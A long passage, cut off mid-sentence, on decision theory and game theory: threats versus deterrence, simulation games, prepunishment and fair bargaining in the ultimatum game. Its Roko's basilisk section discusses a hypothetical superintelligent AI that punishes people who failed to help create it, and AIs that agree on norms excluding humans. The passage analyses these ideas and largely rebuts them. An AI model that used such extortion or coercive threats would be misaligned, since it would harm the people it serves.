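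Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because it can learn whatever it likes and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said his argument didn't depend on such a fear. The earlier self still has to decide, before knowing a given fact, whether later acts should depend on it, and it will decide badly if its starting beliefs are bad enough.

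An agent that learns everything and then chooses which parts to use is still open to influence, because its choice depends on everything it has learned and the opponent can influence that choice. Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would remove the difficulty. It makes an agent better at beating a human at the board game Go, but not at beating a copy of itself. Likewise, better reasoners can find cleverer ways both to coordinate and to take a little more than their share.

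Another proposal is for an agent to make its own commitment before simulating its opponent. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, suggested that this would let the agent easily resist the opponent's influence ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster, although an agent that commits before simulating its opponent can't know how large the overlap will be.

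### When one side can simulate the other

Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker avoid most of these difficulties because the predictor isn't strategic. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, acts on his forecast in a fixed way, regardless of how this affects his bargaining position. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which the predictor is also a player and decides whether to pay for a simulation that reveals exactly what the other player will do.

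In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble split a profit of $50,000, and if it defects, Bobble takes all of the money. Without simulation, the system is so likely to defect that Alice declines. If she can simulate it for $7,000, there is also an equilibrium in which it defects only 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without simulating. Compared with declining, she gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

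Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players in this way if it uses few enough resources, whenever a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. They assume that the simulation reveals the result of any random choice the simulated player makes. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2024) lets the simulated player randomise in a way that the simulator can't foresee, and the gains can then disappear.

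Simulation has a different effect in Chicken, where trust isn't the obstacle. Suppose somebody pays one driver to always simulate the other. The other driver knows that he will respond to whatever he sees, so she drives straight on, and the outcome in which she swerves is no longer an equilibrium. In the cheating game, A would get 2 if it were certain to simulate B, and B would get 0 if it were certain to simulate A. In Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, simulation can help the player who has to do it. Two people want to meet but prefer different places. If each chooses at random, they often miss each other, and both do worse on average than if they had met at either place. A player who always simulates the other will meet them, though at the other's favourite place.

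Being able to simulate the other player can hurt the simulator, even when simulation is free and voluntary. In one of the paper's games, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 if simulation is impossible. Free simulation adds a second equilibrium, in which the other player commits to a different move. The simulator then gets only 1 from its best reply, and the other player gets 2.

Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. Two people could earn 100 each by starting a business together, with one of them keeping the money in a password-protected account. If her partner can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100. The damage comes from lost privacy rather than threats, because the model assumes that a simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns and so never punishes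 at a loss. In the cheating game, that assumption would make every B that simulates forgive. Kovařík and colleagues say the assumption limits how widely their results apply.

### Telling a deterrent from a threat

People who favour timeless decision theory often recommend both punishing defectors and ignoring threats. But B's plan to punish cheating, even though this leaves B worse off, is a threat by the usual definition. An A that ignores threats will therefore cheat, and can describe this as refusing to give in to blackmail.

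An argument from an online discussion of the theory shows how hard it is to distinguish refusing every threat from making a threat regardless of the response. A has a cookie worth 1 unit. B can send A a letter threatening to destroy the universe, an infinite loss for both, unless A hands over the cookie. If A refuses all threats and B foresees this, B sends nothing and A keeps the cookie. If B sends the letter whatever it expects A to do and A foresees this, A hands over the cookie. A is in effect warning B that sending the letter will destroy the universe, and B is giving A the same warning about refusing. The two policies are the same with the players swapped. According to the argument, the theory therefore can't recommend that A refuse every threat, because it would also have to recommend that B send the letter regardless, which would be a disaster for both.

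The last step is too strong. One commenter replied that a timeless agent can treat another agent's choice as following from its own only when the same computation produces both. A and B are in different positions, so A can refuse without making it logically necessary that B sends the letter. But the argument does show that the payoffs alone aren't enough to tell which side is making the threat. Siding with A requires another fact, such as that the cookie belonged to A.

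That further fact might be a default outcome, since a threat, unlike an offer, leaves its target with no option as good as the default. Without a default, not blowing up your car would seem to be a gift to you. One difficulty is that the default can no longer happen by the time the target decides how to respond. This matters less to an updateless agent, which already gives weight to histories it knows didn't happen, but it still has to know which history is the default.

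People don't always take the default outcome to be the one in which nobody does anything. Suppose a child is drowning and a passer-by offers to save her for $1,000. She would die if he did nothing, so his offer makes things better. Many people would still call it extortion, because they think he ought to save her anyway. When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of putting lives at risk, because each has a different default in mind.

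The cheating game has the same ambiguity, because its payoffs are consistent with either of two defaults. If the default is a fair deal, A does the first harm by cheating, which takes 2 from B, and B's policy protects the default. If the default is what happens when B never does anything, A gets 3 by cheating. B's policy then leaves A to choose between 2 and −1, both worse than 3, so B is the blackmailer.

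Another test is what the other party would do if it thought its target couldn't respond to incentives. A kind passer-by would save the child even if nobody could pay him, so his demand for $1,000 is a threat. The same demand is an offer if it comes from an indifferent passer-by who would otherwise walk on. We can apply this test without deciding what anyone ought to do, but it rewards agents who make themselves cruel, because threatening a harm they would enjoy inflicting anyway no longer counts as a threat.

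By this test, both of the firm policies in the Chicken table are threats. In the cheating game, B's policy of punishing is a threat because B would gain nothing by punishing an A that couldn't respond to incentives, and so would forgive it. A's act of cheating isn't a threat, because A would also cheat a B that couldn't respond, which brings A 3. But A's *policy* of always cheating is a threat, because it includes cheating a B that is certain to punish. That costs A 3 compared with fair dealing, and A would plan to do it only to make B yield. Classing both policies as threats seems right, but it doesn't justify either player in ignoring the other.

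Asking which proposals an agent would like to attract doesn't help, because B wants to meet fewer cheats and A wants to meet fewer punishers. One commenter suggested that people call their own threats deterrence and other people's escalation or blackmail.

An agreed standard of fairness does better. Schelling described outcomes that people expect one another to settle on because they stand out, now known as Schelling points. One suggestion is that we call it blackmail when such a point exists and somebody tries to force us below it. In the cheating game, two units each is an obvious candidate. A pushes B below it by cheating, while B only threatens to push A below it if A cheats first. Punishing defectors is then consistent with ignoring threats, because both are responses to someone who takes, or tries to get, more than the standard allows.

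But this standard comes from outside the decision theory. The theory works for any preferences, so it can't determine whether B's share is fair, and A may have a different standard, as the agents with the two bargaining formulas did. Even an equal split can be a poor standard of fairness. Suppose a silk merchant meets three highwaymen one after another, each of whom can burn the silk, and agrees each time to split what he has left. He arrives with an eighth of it, which may not be enough to keep him in business. If he thinks anything more than a small toll is robbery and the highwaymen think half is fair, they will lose the silk even though nobody meant to demand an unfair share.

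### The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

Yudkowsky has also defended ignoring threats without appealing to fairness. He wrote that a rational agent should always do at least as well for itself as a rock, since it can always behave like one. He allowed one exception, for an opponent that wants to punish particular ways of deciding and will accept a loss to do so. An agent gains from being able to respond to offers that benefit both sides, but he sees no gain in being able to respond to threats.

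His example adds a third option, "nuke", to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If either player chooses it, both get −100. The other payoffs can stay at 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one side defects. A later post, *blackmail nukes and the prisoners dilemma*, puts the baron and countess from *The Blackmail Equation* in the same game. In the post's "nuclear blackmail" tactic, the baron defects if the countess cooperates and nukes otherwise. If she takes the tactic as fixed, she cooperates and gets 0, since the alternative is −100.

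The baron would have no reason to plan this against a rock that always defects, because a rock can't change its behaviour in response to his plan. He would defect, and both would get 1. The countess therefore seems to do better as a rock, as long as she can still move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation when the other side offers it.

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) replies by describing a player who has a good reason to nuke rocks. He wants his other victims to know that they would gain nothing by turning themselves into rocks, and he is willing to nuke an occasional rock to keep them obedient. He has, in effect, made himself a rock that always plays the aggressive move in Chicken. The post then raises the question of whether an agent that uses a logical decision theory should defy him and get both of them nuked, or give in.

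The answer depends on how many rocks there are and how many players are like him. Compared with mutual defection, he gains 2 from each victim who gives in and loses 101 on each rock he nukes, so nuking rocks benefits him only if each nuking makes at least 51 other victims give in. If those victims would otherwise have cooperated with him, he gains only 1 from each and needs more than 101 of them. A potential victim gets 0 by giving in. If she is a rock, she gets 1 from an opponent who leaves rocks alone and −100 from one who nukes them, so being a rock is better only if fewer than one opponent in 101 would nuke her.

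Yudkowsky's exception covers this player, who accepts a loss to punish a particular way of deciding, but the argument then depends mostly on that exception. Whether an agent gains from being able to respond to threats depends on how many opponents in the population would punish it for not responding, and thinking about rocks can't settle that. If nearly everyone were a rock, nuking them would be ruinous and hardly anybody would do it, but the threat could sustain itself if rocks were rare.

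B's policy of always punishing has the same structure as the policy of nuking rocks. An A that always cheats is a rock, because it has given up the ability to respond to punishment. With the averages used earlier, becoming a rock leaves A better off only if more than six in seven Bs yield. Against a determined B, A gets −1 as a rock but would have got 2 if it had been able to respond. A victim who complies gets 0 from the nuker, while an A that complies gets 2, the same as B. B's policy is fairer in this respect, but a timeless agent would take that into account only if it affected how others respond.

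Punishing an A that always cheats can't change what it does, but B's policy may have affected whether A became a constant cheater. A responsive agent that expects B to forgive anyone B can't deter has a reason to make itself undeterrable, and it can foresee whether this will work.

Suppose that a share *s* of the always-cheating As that a forgiving B would meet became so for this reason, and would have dealt fairly if B had planned to punish them. The rest would have cheated whatever B planned. Forgiving them all gives B 0. A policy of punishing gives B 2 from the As that stay responsive and −1 from the others, an average of

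2*s* − (1 − *s*) = 3*s* − 1

Punishing is therefore the better policy when *s* is above one third. This modifies the earlier case for sparing unresponsive As that carry a mark. The mark is a good reason for B to forgive only if A didn't acquire it in order to be forgiven, so B needs to know both that A is unresponsive and how it became so.

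## Punishing people who acted before the punisher existed

In the cases so far, A could study B before deciding whether to cheat. Suppose instead that A decides years before anyone builds B. B can't announce a policy, post a bond or point to people it has already punished, so it can deter A only if A predicts what B would do once built.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a user called Roko posted an argument about such a case on LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky had founded. It concerned a future artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any person and built to do what humanity would want on reflection. Such an AI could do so much good that it would want people to have created it as early as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about threats to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to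 reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, making the AI more likely to be created.

Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, because they had a better chance of simulating its reasoning. People named the argument Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it would supposedly endanger a person. Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but thought a utilitarian agent might inflict it anyway. He concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way.

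LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* reduces the argument to two agents who know each other's source code. The later agent promises to do things the earlier one likes if she left it a large sum of money, and threatens to do things she dislikes if she didn't. If the later agent follows causal decision theory, she can see from its code that it won't waste resources on punishing her for a choice she has already made. If it follows timeless or updateless decision theory, its decision and her prediction of it depend on the same computation, so it may have a reason to carry out the threat.

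The argument is stronger for an updateless agent than for a timeless one. An AI deciding whether to punish has already seen that it exists. A timeless AI may therefore no longer care about histories in which people failed to build it, just as a timeless B may forgive A once A has cheated.

Most LessWrong users rejected Roko's argument. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which led many outsiders to assume that the forum's users believed the argument. He later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in hearing about it.

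### What the threat would need

One participant in another LessWrong discussion, *When should you punish someone for a crime they will commit*, gave a general rule. Planning to punish is worthwhile if it makes the crime so much less likely that the benefit exceeds the cost of punishing times the chance of having to do it. If the plan lowers the chance of a crime from *r* to *q*, the crime does harm *h* and punishing costs *c*, the rule is

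(*r* − *q*) × *h* > *q* × *c*

In the cheating game, *h* is 2 and *c* is 1, so B should plan to punish if 2*r* is greater than 3*q*, as before. The formula doesn't require the punisher to exist when the other person acts. But for Roko's threat to satisfy it, four things must be true:

1. The earlier person can predict the later agent's policy in enough detail.
2. Her prediction depends on that policy, so that a different policy would have led her to a different prediction.
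3. She would act differently because of what she predicts.
4. The agent gains more from the people who respond than it loses by punishing those who don't.

Yudkowsky set out his objections on Reddit in 2014. The most obvious was that an AI that already exists would gain nothing by using resources to punish people. He didn't rely on this argument alone because, he noted, it can be formalised with causal decision theory, which his own theory was meant to replace. He also argued that two agents need to know a great deal about each other to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even when both want to. As far as he could tell, nobody on Earth knew enough about any future AI to become its blackmail victim, even if they tried.

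*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, an anonymous post that disputes the usual replies, argues that a person needs to understand only the small part of the AI's reasoning that determines whether it punishes, and that she can already follow Roko's argument. But understanding an argument for punishing doesn't tell her that the AI will act on it. The AI might reject the argument for reasons she hasn't thought of, or its designers might have ruled out such punishments. To know that neither will happen, she would need to understand much more of its mind.

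A correct prediction gives the AI no reason to punish if it was a lucky guess. Suppose a person expects punishment because of a film she saw. She would have expected it whatever the AI's policy was, so the AI gains nothing by making her expectation true. She is like Neal's predictor who judges people by their schooling, except that she is also the potential victim. The anonymous post's best answer is that the person and the AI may go through the same reasoning, so that their conclusions agree for the same reason that the two calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune show the same result. That is possible in principle, but only if she reasons correctly about a mind far more capable than hers.

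Yudkowsky added that the AI would most like to have people believe in the punishment and not have to punish anyone. A person has a reason to obey only if they can tell a real plan to punish from a bluff. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would work to acquire that ability, since it would mainly give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threat.

### People who ignore the threat and people who obey

The AI has no reason to plan to punish a person who would ignore the threat whatever she predicted. The plan wouldn't change what she does, and it would commit the AI to the effort of punishing her. This holds even if the AI is updateless, like a B that plans to forgive an A it could never have deterred, so her safety doesn't depend on the AI deciding later not to punish her. A cruel AI might hurt her for other reasons, but if it would hurt her whether or not she obeyed, she would have no reason to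 obey.

The order of events also helps her. In the earlier blackmail cases, the side whose policy the other took as given had the advantage. An AI can learn about people of the past from what they wrote and did, but they have no such records of the AI. It can therefore adapt to her policy much more easily than she can adapt to its.

Like the player who nukes rocks, the AI might still plan to punish people who ignore threats so that others don't learn to ignore them. But this would work only if the others could predict the policy and their predictions depended on it. The plan therefore doesn't fix the lack of knowledge that made the original threat ineffective.

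In a comment on Roko's original post, Yudkowsky again advised responding to offers and not to threats. He thought this was an obvious equilibrium but had no proof. According to LessWrong, nobody has yet formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail.

The case is less clear if some people would obey. Suppose a million people hear of the argument and a thousand of them help to build the AI out of fear. If all thousand correctly foresaw its policy and would otherwise have done nothing, punishing the remaining 999,000 is worthwhile for the AI as long as each helper is worth more than 999 times the resources used in one punishment. But if only ten responded to its actual policy and the other 990 were guessing, the AI would have had the help of those 990 whatever its policy was. Each of the ten would then have to be worth almost 100,000 times the resources used in one punishment.

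A powerful enough AI might find even that worthwhile, because punishing could take few of its resources and coming into existence might be worth a great deal to it. The anonymous post suggests that it could use even fewer by punishing people in only a small, random share of the possible worlds. The fourth condition may therefore be easy to meet if the other three hold for at least some people. But if nobody's help depends on the AI's actual policy, punishing wastes whatever resources it takes. Nobody has shown that anyone's help does depend on it, and fear of the idea isn't evidence that it does, because people who only guess at the policy can be just as frightened.

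A critical encyclopedia article, also called *Roko's basilisk*, compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which recommends religious belief because of what God might do to unbelievers. A common objection to the wager is that different gods might demand different things. Likewise, many AIs might come to exist, and each might threaten people who helped the others. The anonymous post replies that AIs able to make acausal threats should also be able to coordinate. But a person would then have to predict the terms of their agreement as well, which is even harder than predicting one AI.

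The post also criticizes LessWrong users for agreeing that the threat fails without agreeing on why. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the threat needs all four conditions, so people can agree that it fails while disagreeing about which condition isn't met.

### Punishment before the offence

A punisher could also act first, on a prediction of the crime. In 1992 the philosopher Christopher New argued that such "prepunishment" could be morally permissible. Most philosophers who objected said it was unjust, and assumed that anyone who judges punishment by its results should have no problem with it. Greene (2021) argues in *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* that this assumption is wrong, because deterring crime is one of the main results punishment is supposed to have.

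Greene imagines a company called MegaTech that lets its employees collect their own pay from a vault every Friday. On Monday it predicts who would steal and fires them. One employee wants the money but would never risk any punishment to get it. If he reaches the vault on Friday, he knows that the company hasn't fired him and that nothing he does now can change Monday's prediction. He therefore has no reason to fear punishment and would steal, so MegaTech fires him on Monday. Once he was in the vault, even a weak system of punishing thieves afterwards would deter him more than this policy does.

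A legal system that punished only in advance would change the outcome for people who obey the law only because they fear punishment. People who would obey anyway would not be punished, and people whom no threat deters would offend under either system. But those who obey out of fear would have no later punishment to deter them, so the authorities would predict that they would offend and imprison them. They could avoid this by losing the desire to offend or by making the offence impossible. For example, a man who would shoot his ex-wife if he had a gun could decide not to buy one, provided that the authorities wait until someone has bought a gun before making a prediction. Greene therefore recommends that nobody be prepunished before taking a substantial step towards the crime.

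Combining punishment before the crime with punishment after it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the authorities punish 80% of would-be thieves beforehand and 10% of the rest afterwards. They punish 82% in total, but a thief already in the vault faces only a 10% risk. If they punish 10% beforehand and 80% of the rest afterwards, the total is still 82%, but the thief in the vault faces an 80% risk. Greene concludes that punishment afterwards should remain much more reliable than punishment beforehand.

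Kaiserman's *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* considers a similar objection, that someone whom the state has already punished has nothing left to lose by offending. Kaiserman replies that ordinary punishment can't prevent the crime it punishes either, and that both kinds have to be justified by preventing other crimes. The paper uses "prepunishment" only for punishing crimes that will in fact happen, which excludes MegaTech's preventive firings.

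He then supposes that the state prepunishes only those murderers it couldn't catch afterwards. Say it could catch 50% of murderers after the crime, another 30% only before it, and 20% never. Prepunishment then raises the chance of punishment from 50% to 80% for a potential murderer who doesn't know which group he would be in. If he is about to pull the trigger and nobody has punished him, he can rule out the 30% group, but his chance of punishment is still 50/70, or about 71%.

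Kaiserman grants that the state could deter this man equally well by sending each person in the middle group a letter saying that it knew of the future crime and wouldn't be able to punish it afterwards. He would learn as much from not receiving a letter as from not being punished. But prepunishment also gives people a stronger reason, much earlier, to avoid conspiracies or stop nursing resentments, and parents and teachers a stronger reason to guide them. This fits well with Greene's argument, since Greene agrees that the threat of prepunishment can lead people to change their preferences or limit their own options in advance.

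### Whether the order matters

In Roko's argument, a person who was certain of the punishment could fear it on ordinary causal grounds, but the AI needs some other reason to punish, because punishing can no longer help it. At MegaTech these roles are reversed. The company has an ordinary causal reason to fire a thief on Monday, since that protects the vault on Friday, but the employee in the vault needs some other reason not to steal, because holding back can no longer save his job.

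Timeless and updateless decision theory can both give him a reason not to steal, since he is in much the same position as the traveller at the cash machine. He can reason that the company would have fired him if he were going to steal. Greene notes that causal and evidential decision theorists wouldn't be deterred in such cases, while functional decision theory implies that they should be. If MegaTech's employees followed functional decision theory and the company's predictions depended on their reasoning, those who cared only about avoiding punishment would keep their jobs. If the company judged them by age or schooling, they would again have no reason not to steal.

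As Schwarz says, nobody disputes that an agent who can bind itself before the prediction should do so. The theories therefore disagree here only about employees who didn't bind themselves in time.

Timeless and updateless decision theory may lead to different choices if the company whips predicted thieves on Monday but still lets them into the vault on Friday. An employee who has been whipped knows that the company expected him to steal. One participant in *When should you punish someone for a crime they will commit* argued that he still shouldn't steal, just as an agent in Newcomb's problem should take only the second box even after seeing that it is empty. An accurate predictor could never show an empty box to an agent who would do this. Another participant gave the usual reply that this is a good plan beforehand but the wrong choice for someone who sees an empty box. An updateless employee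 follows the first argument and doesn't steal, while a timeless one has updated on the whipping and may steal, for the same reason that a timeless B may forgive after being cheated.

Another participant in that discussion proposed announcing the policy but hiding each punishment until after the crime. This would also deter evidential decision theorists, because someone who doesn't yet know whether she has been punished would treat her own decision to offend as evidence that she has.

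An updateless agent therefore cares how far each side's choice depends on the other's policy and has no reason to care about the order in itself. The formula for when to punish contains no dates. For a timeless agent the order can matter, because it determines what the agent has already seen when it chooses. In practice the order matters under either theory because, as Kaiserman observes, the world is full of records of the past and seems to contain none of the future. A later punisher can usually find out what somebody did, while an earlier person has to guess what the punisher will be like.

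### Norms instead of individual threats

The researcher Andrew Critch thinks people who worry about Roko's basilisk should ask which norms a great many agents, including ones who can never meet, could all accept, instead of concentrating on bargains with one particular agent. He calls this "acausal normalcy" because he expects the answers to resemble ordinary human morality. His main example is respect for boundaries, such as getting someone's consent before entering their home. He thinks moral philosophers have long asked a similar question.

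Critch points out that agents in acausal bargaining can reason about one another with proofs, which needn't go on forever. In the usual picture, each side simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end. Critch relies on Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group keeps a norm, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. By the lemma, if □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* is provable, then *x* is provable too. In other words, suppose the members will keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of everyone's keeping it would lead everyone to keep it. Then they all keep it.

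This makes the earlier person's task easier, because she may be able to work out a widely acceptable norm without knowing any particular AI's code. If most agents would reject extortion, an AI that practised it might also lose the cooperation of many others. But the lemma applies to any *x*, including a cruel norm, so it shows how agents could agree on a norm, but not which one they would choose. Critch argues for boundaries because he expects agents to find them widely acceptable, and he leaves a full argument for later.

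*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* objects that powerful AIs might agree on norms that protect only one another, much as people respect each other's interests while killing and eating animals. Critch's view can't rule this out, because he doesn't claim that AIs would discover and obey his norms automatically. Leaving humans out of the norms would remove one possible restraint on AIs that ignored human interests, but those AIs would still need a reason to spend resources on punishing people who had acted before they existed.

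## How much to punish an unfair offer

In the cheating game, B must either forgive A or do 4 units of damage to A. In other disputes, both the size of the unfair demand and the harshness of the response can vary. A simple example is the ultimatum game, which economists have used in many experiments.

An experimenter offers $10 to two people who will play only once. One of them, the proposer, suggests a split in whole dollars. If the other, the responder, accepts, they divide the money that way. Otherwise both get nothing. A low offer corresponds to cheating, and refusing it to punishing. Refusing an offer of $1 costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9.

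A responder who follows causal decision theory accepts $1 because it is more than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers $1. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Ultimatum Game* that an evidential responder also accepts. A timeless responder may accept too once it has updated on the offer, but an updateless one also considers how its policy would affect the offers it receives.

The game models bargains in which neither side can trade with anyone else. Suppose a car is worth $5,000 to the only seller in town and $8,000 to the only buyer. Any price between those figures benefits both, and a sale creates $3,000 of value for them to share. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 is in effect offering the seller $1 out of $10.

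An updateless responder can do better than an even split against a causal proposer that can simulate it. The responder can refuse everything below $9, and the proposer will offer $9 because keeping $1 is better than keeping nothing. But if the proposer can also choose its policy without regard to the responder's, it may plan never to offer more than $1, and both will end up with nothing. Arbital's online guide *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* says that nobody has derived a unique solution for two agents of this kind. Yudkowsky's informal proposal starts from a standard of fairness, such as $5 each, and works out how a responder can defend it without wasting too much.

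### Refusing some of the time

A responder who accepts everything will receive the lowest possible offers. One who refuses everything below $5 gives the proposer a good reason to offer $5. But if offers could include cents and an honest proposer thought $4.99 was the responder's fair share, the two would lose the whole $10 over a one-cent disagreement.

The responder can avoid both problems by sometimes accepting a low offer. Let *S* be the total, *F* the responder's fair share and *o* an offer below *F*, which the responder accepts with probability *p*. A fair offer gives the proposer *S* − *F* for certain. A lower offer gives it *S* − *o* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. The lower offer is therefore worse for the proposer as long as

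*p* × (*S* − *o*) < *S* − *F*

or, dividing both sides by *S* − *o*,

*p* < (*S* − *F*)/(*S* − *o*)

The responder accepts with a probability just below this limit. If $5 is fair, it refuses an offer of $4 about 17% of the time and an offer of $1 about 44% of the time. In both cases the proposer averages a little under $5, while a fair offer would have earned it $5 for certain. The responder accepts offers above $5, but these also leave the proposer with less than $5.

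Yudkowsky raises the fraction to the power of 1.01 to keep the probability below the limit. The proposer then averages about $4.99 when it offers $4 and $4.97 when it offers $1, so it earns slightly less by making the greedier offer.

The formula also gives the right size of punishment. The responder refuses with a probability of about (*F* − *o*)/(*S* − *o*), and each refusal costs the proposer *S* − *o*, so the proposer loses about *F* − *o* on average, the extra amount it tried to take. A proposer who offers $4 tries to take an extra $1 and loses slightly more than $1 on average through refusals. Any milder policy would leave low offers profitable, and any harsher one would waste money the responder could have kept.

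Suppose instead that the responder accepted with a probability equal to the share offered, so that it took $4 only 40% of the time. The proposer's best offer would still be $5, but the responder would refuse even that half the time.

The responder can randomize before hearing the offer instead of after. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* observed that a policy of this kind is equivalent to drawing a minimum acceptable offer at random and refusing anything lower. If the fair share is $5, the minimum would be zero about half the time and somewhere between zero and $5 otherwise. But the proposer must not be able to foresee the result of the draw. If it could, and offers could be any amount, it would offer exactly the minimum each time, and the responder would average only about $1.53.

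### How people respond

Real proposers are much more generous than the causal analysis implies. According to *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (2014), they usually offer 40% to 50% of the money, and responders frequently refuse offers below 30%. The table compares the rule with acceptance rates that Yudkowsky takes from one experiment.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance under the rule | People who accept | Proposer's average against people |
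|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | just under 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | just under 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | just under 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | just under 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

People refuse $4 about as often as the rule requires, but they refuse lower offers much more often than it requires. A proposer facing them does best by offering $5, and that would still be true if they refused $3 far less often. However, a proposer does better by offering $4 to people who score well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. They accept $4 about 92% of the time, so the proposer averages $5.52, compared with $4.95 from offering them $5.

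Yudkowsky suggests that harsh refusals might make sense when some other responders are "doves", who accept almost anything. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 70%, so the proposer averages $4.90 from them, while doves accept it with probability 90%, so the proposer averages $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove and the proposer can't tell them apart, the proposer averages more than $5 by offering $3. The other responders then have to refuse more often to deter such offers. If they accept $3 only 45% of the time, as people do in the experiment, they can deter it even when half of all responders are doves.

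In another experiment, responders were far more likely to accept $2 when they knew that the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. A simple dislike of unequal shares can't explain this, because the split is the same whether or not the proposer could have offered more. It makes sense if people refuse low offers to discourage them, since nothing could have persuaded this proposer to offer more.

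But people can show this pattern without following a logical decision theory. They don't know each other's algorithms, and they may be protecting their reputations or blaming proposers for offers the proposers chose to make. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) proposes a moral explanation, in which people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they did. In its model, people who give this question enough weight never offer less than they would accept themselves. Evolution could also produce the behaviour. In the simulations of *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game*, random acceptance helped push offers up, because proposers who offered more avoided refusals. The experiments show that refusing low offers can be beneficial, but they don't establish why people do it.

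### When two honest agents disagree

Yudkowsky first proposed a version of this approach in a 2013 post called *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. It describes two agents that can read each other's code and play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

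Two agents get 8 each if both always defect and 12 each if both always cooperate. But one agent might insist on defecting in a single round while the other always cooperates, which would give it 14 and its partner 9. The partner would do better by accepting than if both always defected, but an agent known to accept such terms would be offered nothing better, so Yudkowsky thinks the partner should refuse.

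The harder case is a partner who isn't trying to exploit anyone and sincerely thinks that 11 for the agent and 13 for itself is fair. (The numbers are illustrative, since these four rounds can't quite produce that result.) If the agent agreed, it would reward others for adopting self-serving ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky's solution is for the agent to accept something like 10 for itself and 11 for the partner. Both do better than they would with 8 each, but the partner gets less than the 12 it would have got from an even split.

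Each agent can prepare for such disagreements by listing outcomes it would accept. The list starts with the outcome it considers fair, and each later outcome is less fair to the agent and worse for the other side. For example, it might accept 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. If the two lists share an outcome, the agents settle on it. Otherwise, they defect.

A commenter introduced the use of chance, suggesting that the agent accept a split of 11 for itself and 13 for its partner with probability 80%, and defect otherwise. The partner would then average 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from an even split. Somebody objected that the partner could still exploit the agent, because the agent would get less than its fair share while the partner would get no less than its own. The commenter replied that the agent could lower the partner's average slightly, which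 is what the later rule does.

Suppose that two agents have $100 to divide and each sincerely believes that its fair share is $60. The first proposes $60 for itself and $40 for the second. The second agent's limit is (100 − 60)/(100 − 40), so it accepts with a probability just below two thirds. On average, the first agent gets about $40 and the second about $26.70. If the second had refused every offer below $60, both would have got nothing. The first agent could have had $40 for certain by offering the second $60, so it gains nothing by insisting on its own standard.

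In the comments on the 2013 post, Armstrong proposed a less wasteful method. Each agent states the division of the money it considers fair, then receives the share that the *other* agent considers fair for it. Both would get $40 in this example, so the second agent would do much better than under random refusal and the first would do no worse.

Under Armstrong's method, an agent's claim affects only what the other side gets, so the agent neither gains nor loses by exaggerating. One commenter imagined "pirates", who maximise their own payoff and break ties by choosing the outcome that is worse for the other side. A pirate could claim the full $100, leaving its partner with nothing, at no loss to itself. Even a tiny penalty of the kind Yudkowsky proposed would make this behaviour unprofitable. Armstrong noted that agents could still blackmail each other while negotiating over which claims to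 make.

Other commenters worked out that Armstrong's method is the special case of Yudkowsky's in which the penalty is zero, and that the results approach Armstrong's as the penalties get smaller. A larger penalty puts more pressure on others to adopt the agent's standard, but it leads to greater losses when both sides honestly disagree.

Some waste may be unavoidable. Armstrong proved that every bargaining method that always reaches an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, gives somebody a reason to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky developed his approach in response to this proof.

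### Nonexploited bargaining

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives the idea a more general mathematical form, called nonexploited bargaining. Each player has a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, including any in which it exploits somebody else. The method chooses an outcome that is efficient among those in every player's fair set.

This only works if the fair sets overlap. To guarantee that they do, the method requires each player to have a response that leaves it unexploited, whatever the others do. The set of these responses must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set, and it must not jump as the others change their behaviour. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some outcome is in every fair set.

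In one example, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to fall 0.1 short of 0.8. Both end up with about 0.77. If the two agents with $100 used the same penalty, each would get *x*, where

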